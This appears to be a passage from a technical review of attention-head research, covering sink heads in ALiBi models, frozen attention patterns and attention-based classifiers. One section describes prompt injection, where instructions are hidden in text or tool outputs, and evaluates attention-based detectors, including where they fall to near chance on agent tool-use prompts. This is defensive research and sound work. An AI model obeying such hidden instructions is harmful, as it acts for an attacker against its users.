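A head that writes almost nothing might be spare capacity that the model never needed, or training might have left it stuck in a useless state. Schallon (2026) argues for the second view in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, against work such as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, which treats sink heads as candidates for removal.

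Schallon studied BLOOM, a family of language models that use a position encoding called ALiBi. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each query-key score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. With *H* heads per layer, numbered from 0, the penalty per token of distance in head *h* is

$$m_h=2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

In four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31% to 44% of heads gave most of their attention to the first token. These were mostly higher-numbered heads, mainly heads 9 to 15 in models with 16 heads per layer. Schallon attributes this to a steeper distance penalty in the higher-numbered heads, which supposedly makes them attend to the first token.

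The formula implies the opposite. With 16 heads, the penalty per token is 0.71 in head 0 and 0.0039 in head 15. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is about 71 in head 0, which normally leaves no attention for the first token. In head 15 it is 0.39, which lowers the first token's weight relative to the current token by only about a third. The sinks therefore appear in the heads best able to attend to distant tokens. ALiBi probably influences which heads become sinks, since the penalty is the main built-in difference between heads in a layer, but it may do so by preventing the lower-numbered heads from attending to the first token. Sinks are also common in models that don't use ALiBi, such as Pythia, OLMo and Llama.

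The evidence that sink heads can change is stronger. In the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, Schallon gave selected heads new random query, key and value matrices, and set their output matrices to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first. He then trained only these heads in two rounds. The number of heads classed as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without resetting them recovered none, even after 15 passes through the data.

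But "healthy" mainly means that a head gives no more than half of its attention to the first token. This label comes from attention weights, so it doesn't show that the recovered heads write anything useful. A direct test would be to zero these heads in both the original and repaired models and compare the damage.

Schallon does report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, with lower values being better:

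| Model | Text used for the repair | 12 other prompts | C4 web text held out from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.99 | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Repaired on a selected collection of texts | 15.10 | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired on C4 | 20.80 on C4 training text | 29.59 | 29.30 |

Each repaired model was better than the original at predicting the kind of text used for its repair, whether that text was new or familiar, but worse at predicting other text. Schallon interprets this as specialization rather than a loss of capacity. But the original model had no extra training on these texts, so the gains might come from the training rather than from having more active heads.

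Schallon also reset a column of 18 heads, 14 of which were already healthy. Perplexity on the training text fell further than when he had reset only the collapsed heads, reaching a low of 12.70. If resetting mostly healthy heads brings an additional gain, a gain after resetting sink heads is weak evidence that they were damaged. Schallon concludes that even the healthy heads had settled into patterns that could be improved.

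The two views are also partly compatible. A head may contribute nothing to a finished model, so that removing it does no harm, and still be able to learn something useful with further training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested what heads contribute to a finished model, while Schallon tried to change what they could contribute after more training.

### Freezing a pattern without deleting the head

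If a head's attention pattern barely changes between inputs, the model could reuse one stored pattern instead of computing a new one each time. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (September 2026) tries this halfway through training. It measures each head's attention on a small sample of texts, ranks the heads by how much their patterns vary, and replaces the pattern of each of the least variable heads with that head's average.

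The replaced heads continue to read the current text. Only their attention weights are fixed, while their value and output matrices keep training. A fixed pattern for position *i* attending to position *j* has the form

$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{\alpha(k)+\rho(i-k)}}$$

where α is a preference for particular positions and ρ is a preference for particular distances. A sink head would have a high value of α for the first position. A previous-token head would have a high value of ρ for a distance of 1.

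A previous-token head shows why a head with a fixed attention pattern can still be essential. At "Okafor", it writes information about "Rosalind" or "Mary", depending on which name comes before. Holding the pattern fixed preserves this difference, but deleting the head removes it. An induction head that relies on the information then can no longer locate the matching position.

In each of three smaller models, Xu found one head whose attention to the previous token was between about 23,600 and 81,800 times the baseline. That would be roughly 99% of the head's attention or more if the baseline is the average weight on the other tokens. Models can also depend heavily on their previous-token heads, as Pythia 1B did on the name task. The attention pattern of a nearly perfect previous-token head should therefore be easy to freeze, but deleting the head may hurt the model's predictions more than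 deleting most other heads.

The possible combinations look like this:

| Head | Attention pattern | Output | Freeze the pattern? | Delete the head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink with a short value vector and little other input | Fixed | Almost nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Sink with a long value vector | Fixed | Nearly the same on every prompt | Yes | Only if a constant replaces its output |
| Previous-token head | Fixed | Depends on the preceding word | Yes | No, if the model uses that word |
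| Head with changing attention to short value vectors | Variable | Almost nothing | Unnecessary | Yes |

The second row assumes that every prompt starts with the same marker. The first position can't attend to later positions, so its value vector is then the same on every prompt.

In practice, when a quarter of all heads were replaced, the variance ranking selected mostly early-layer heads with unusually diffuse attention. These heads gave 19.0% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for other heads in a layer-matched comparison. The score adds up squared differences between weights, so it tends to be low when all the weights are small, even if the head attends to different tokens each time. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a random half of 1,000 tokens each time. Its squared differences from the average pattern sum to 0.001 for each attending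 position. If a previous-token head that normally gives all its attention to one token moves a tenth of it to another, the sum is 0.02, or 20 times as much.

The study treats the score as a measure of reconstruction error, not importance. But the score reflects more than concentration. Among heads with similar entropy and depth, freezing those with higher variance still tended to do more damage (a partial rank correlation of 0.543). The size of a head's output was a weaker predictor of this damage, although it worked best for finding removable heads in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests.

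Freezing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Training updates after the freeze ran about 6% to 7% faster. Freezing randomly chosen heads from the same layers nearly doubled the loss in quality in the smaller model, so the variance ranking identified heads whose patterns were easier to freeze.

When the researchers deleted the same low-variance heads instead, perplexity was higher after the same number of training tokens. The heads' outputs were therefore still useful even though their attention patterns hardly changed. But deletion makes training faster, so in one comparison with equal training time the model processed more text and deletion gave the better result. Freezing did better than deletion in a later test that began after longer training with ordinary attention.

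That test also deleted heads chosen by another method, which uses gradients to estimate how much the model's error would change if a head's output became slightly smaller. Deleting those heads gave lower perplexity than freezing the low-variance ones, whether the comparison held the amount of text or the time equal. But on a task of recalling pairs of items, the smaller models with frozen heads did better than both kinds of pruned model. After training on texts with eight pairs, they recalled more than the pruned models did on texts with 24 to 64 pairs.

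## Attention statistics used to detect and predict

If a head's attention reliably differs between two kinds of input, or between a model's right and wrong answers, it can be used to tell them apart, even when nobody knows what the head contributes to the output. Confirming that the difference is reliable requires tests on new cases, but no ablation.

Attention statistics can be used to detect prompt injection. An application typically gives a language model an instruction, such as "correct the grammar of this text", followed by the text. In a prompt injection, somebody hides another instruction in that text. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that some heads then attend less to the original instruction and more to the hidden one, and they built a detector from these heads.

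### Mean attention minus a multiple of the spread

Hung and colleagues add up the attention that a head gives to the instruction from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. They compare this total on normal prompts (N) and attacked prompts (A), and keep the head if

$$(\mu_N-k\,\sigma_N)-(\mu_A+k\,\sigma_A)>0$$

where μ is the mean over prompts, σ is the standard deviation, and *k* is 4.

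Comparing means alone would favour heads whose attention falls a lot on average, even if it varies so much that the values for normal and attacked prompts overlap. Suppose head G gives the instruction .60 of its attention on normal prompts and .30 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of .15 in both cases. Its score is .30 − 1.20, or −.90. Head H gives .30 and .20, with a standard deviation of .01 in both cases, so its score is .10 − .08, or .02. The rule keeps H and rejects G, although G's attention falls three times as far. H is the better detector because a threshold of .25 separates its normal prompts from its attacked ones almost perfectly.

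Variance is an ambiguous sign of what a head does, but here it helps bound how many prompts a threshold misclassifies. By Cantelli's inequality, whatever the distribution, at most one in 17 values can lie four or more standard deviations below the mean, and the same limit applies above it. Hung and colleagues selected heads using 30 random sentences written by GPT-4, each with and without a simple injected instruction. For every head that passes their selection test, some threshold therefore misclassifies at most one of the 30 normal prompts and at most one of the 30 attacked ones.

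On a new prompt, the detector averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction and raises an alarm if the average is low. The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked prompt a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The table shows how the AUROC for Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, varied with *k* on deepset, a dataset of short prompts.

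| *k* | Share of heads kept | Approximate number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | .821 |
| 0 | 83.5% | 855 | .824 |
| 1 | 42.8% | 438 | .825 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 106 | .906 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 22 | .985 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3 | .986 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 | .869 |

Three heads did much better than either one head or all 1,024. If Hung and colleagues set *k* to 4 because of these results, the .986 is slightly inflated, but this hardly matters, since a *k* of 3 does almost as well.

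Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, AUROC was .97 to .99 on deepset and .99 to 1.00 on a second dataset. The rule selected heads using only the synthetic sentences, so neither dataset influenced the selection. Two existing detectors, trained on large collections of injected prompts, scored .90 and .75 on deepset.

Hung and colleagues also suggest that the shift in attention explains why models follow hidden instructions, because the kinds of attack that succeed more often also shift attention more. But the shift could equally occur because earlier layers have already begun to treat the hidden text as the instruction. Similarly, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends to "Mary" because other heads have already predicted it. The detector works whether the shift causes the model to follow the hidden instruction or results from earlier processing.

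### When the prompts change

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the detector on models that act as agents, for example by calling a tool that returns bank records. There, the hidden instruction sits inside a long, structured tool output. They also tried a different way of combining heads, which uses all of them and gives head *h* the weight

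$$w_h=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_N}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

apart from a small correction for stability. Unlike the original rule, this one can use heads that attend *more* to the instruction when there is an attack. The table shows AUROC averaged over the same five models.

| Test prompts | Original rule, synthetic sentences | Original rule, heads chosen on similar prompts | All heads weighted, using similar prompts |
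|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | .97 | .98 | .92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | .89 | .93 | .89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | .72 | .95 | .94 |
| AgentDojo (tool use) | .57 | .62 | .94 |

On AgentDojo, the original detector performed close to chance, and choosing new heads by the same rule barely helped. Weighting all the heads did help, so their attention still contained the information needed for detection. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended more to the instruction during an attack on AgentDojo. The original rule discards all such heads, but they made up 27.1% of the total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets.

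The weights from AgentDojo were also very different from those from any other dataset. Their cosine similarity was between .06 and .17, compared with .80 between two resamples of AgentDojo. The model therefore seems to use different heads on these prompts, or the same heads differently. But Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples to split between training and testing, and the sign of the weight was unstable for about a quarter of the heads, so they don't interpret individual heads.

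Hung and colleagues called their method "training-free", but Kawasaki and Lee dispute this because the method needs labelled examples of normal and attacked prompts to select heads. Kawasaki and Lee also suspect that the length and structure of the tool outputs caused the failure, although Hung and colleagues had reported that the length of the data made little difference.

Attention still transferred between datasets better than the model's last-layer vectors, a richer signal. A classifier trained on those vectors scored .87 to .99 when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, it averaged .58, compared with .75 for the original rule and .79 for the weighted version. One explanation Kawasaki and Lee offer is that attention carries less information about the particular words in a prompt, so a classifier has fewer irrelevant details to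 learn.

### Choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring on another

Selecting heads and testing them on the same prompts inflates their measured AUROC. Suppose that none of 1,024 heads can detect anything, so each has a true AUROC of 0.5. With 30 normal and 30 attacked prompts, each head's measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.075. If the errors are independent, the best of the 1,024 heads will score about 0.74 by luck. On new prompts, that head will score 0.5 on average. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the best useless head would still score about 0.54.

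The heads that Hung and colleagues selected could not plausibly have passed by chance, even with only 30 sentences. If both standard deviations are σ, a head passes only if its two means differ by more than 8σ, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.26σ. The detector had trouble on AgentDojo because the heads didn't behave there as they had on simple sentences.

*Counting on Thinking* gave models one letter per turn and had them report which of two target letters had appeared more often. It chose heads using some conversations and measured their attention on others, to guard against chance results.

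Splitting by conversation matters because some conversations contained ten games, and what happened in one game could affect the next. If games from one conversation had been on both sides of the split, the test would not have been independent. In the single-game experiment, the researchers also used the same heads for answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, so head selection can't explain a difference between the two.

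Even this careful measurement was a poor guide to which letters influenced the answer. With or without reasoning, the answer attended mainly to the first and last letters. But the researchers estimated that the letters had almost equal influence on the answer after reasoning, while the last few dominated without it. In the examples they inspected, the model had written down intermediate counts, and the answer attended partly to those.

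A ranking of heads can be very stable when it is based on enough examples. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* ranks heads by how well a confidence score based on their attention predicts whether an answer is right. On one set of factual questions, the ranking from 1,000 questions had a rank correlation above .97 with the ranking from the remaining questions. Randomly splitting a dataset this way reduces the risk that a ranking reflects chance, but it can't reveal a failure like the one on AgentDojo, because that requires testing on a different kind of prompt.

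### Predicting whether a code completion is correct

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model's next token of Java code would be correct, without choosing any target token. They studied StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

On a 256-token piece of code, each head's attention weights form a grid of 256 by 256 numbers. Katzy and colleagues treated these grids as images and trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of them. They then used the vision model's internal summaries to sort each head's grids into clusters of similar patterns. They trained decision trees to predict whether the completion was correct, based on which cluster each head's grid fell into.

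Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On completions held out from training the trees, accuracy was between 55% and 60% for variable names, true-or-false values and text strings. It was highest, at just over 70%, when the 15-billion-parameter model had to predict the end of a line. These predictions are weak. It would be useful to know whether they improve on the probability that the model assigns to its own token, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

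Katzy and colleagues then used the classifier to choose which heads to zero. They calculated how strongly each head's pattern pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect", and zeroed up to 800 of the heads with the most extreme values. They tested this on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

Zeroing a small number of heads increased the number of correct completions. The largest gain was 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6%, for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. For text strings, the largest gain was 112.

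The 13.6% depends on the artificial balance between right and wrong completions. Suppose the intervention corrected 300 wrong completions and spoiled 29 right ones. On a task that the model normally gets right 90% of the time, the same rates would correct 3.0% of all completions and spoil 2.6%, for a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The 13.6% is also the best result after trying many numbers of zeroed heads, so it may be partly luck. Choosing the number of heads on some completions and measuring the gain on others would remove this problem.

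Zeroing too many heads made every previously correct completion wrong and corrected none of the others. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after zeroing 100 to 400 of them, depending on the task and which end of the ranking they came from. Accuracy fell only gradually when Katzy and colleagues zeroed random heads or heads that the classifier hardly used. The classifier therefore found heads that the model depends on, though the comparison would be stronger if the random heads had come from the same layers as those heads.

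But the classifier did not show whether a head helped or harmed. Removing a few heads could improve accuracy whether their patterns indicated a correct answer or an error. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits in the model compete to produce the answer, so removing part of one can help another, but removing too much disables them all. They say this needs more research.

### Sentences that attract attention from later ones

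*Thought Anchors* uses "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, to look for the important sentences in a model's written reasoning. The study used 20 solutions to maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, written by a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

For each head, the researchers computed the average attention $s_i$ that sentence *i* receives from sentences at least four places later. They then ranked heads by the kurtosis of these values, which measures how far a few of them stand out:

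$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\right)^2}$$

If one of 100 sentences gets more attention than the other 99, which all get equal amounts, the kurtosis is about 98. If five sentences stand out equally, it is about 18, and if 50 do, it is 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Multiplying all the values by the same number doesn't change the kurtosis, so a head can rank high by kurtosis while giving very little attention to any earlier sentence.

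The ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of .67 between heads' kurtosis on the two halves of the problems. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60. But the correlation was .45 even for randomly chosen heads, so most of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. The sentences that receiver heads attended to most were mostly about planning, expressing doubt or checking earlier work.

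The researchers warn that attention weights don't necessarily imply causal links, and they tested the sentences' influence in two other ways. First, they blocked all attention to a sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Second, they generated the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times starting just before it, and compared how often later sentences reappeared with a similar meaning.

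Attention from receiver heads agreed only weakly with either causal test. The average rank correlation was .19 with the effect of blocking attention and .22 with the effect of regenerating the text, though the second was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. The two causal tests had a correlation of only .20 with each other, or .34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. These last two figures compare pairs of sentences instead of single sentences, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first two, but noise in the causal tests probably explains some of the weak agreement. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

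A sentence's position may affect these correlations too. Early sentences share attention with fewer others, and late ones receive more because they are close to everything that follows. The researchers left out the nearest sentences but made no further correction. They report that exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidated their results.

They also zeroed the receiver heads and, as a matched control, random heads from the same layers. Without ablation, the model solved 64.1% of 32 problems. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 removed, accuracy was 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for random ones, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The two conditions differed significantly only with 512 heads removed, over a quarter of the model's total, when accuracy was 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for random ones (p = .02). Even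 then, removing random heads lowered accuracy about three quarters as much as removing receiver heads, so high kurtosis is at best a modest sign that a head matters to the model's accuracy.

An informal follow-up used two distilled models and one maths problem to test how removing receiver heads changes the influence of different sentences. The measured importance of planning sentences roughly doubled, though it should have fallen if receiver heads transmit the influence of those sentences. Removing random heads also raised it. With only one problem and 12 reruns, this is weak evidence against the idea that receiver heads transmit that influence.
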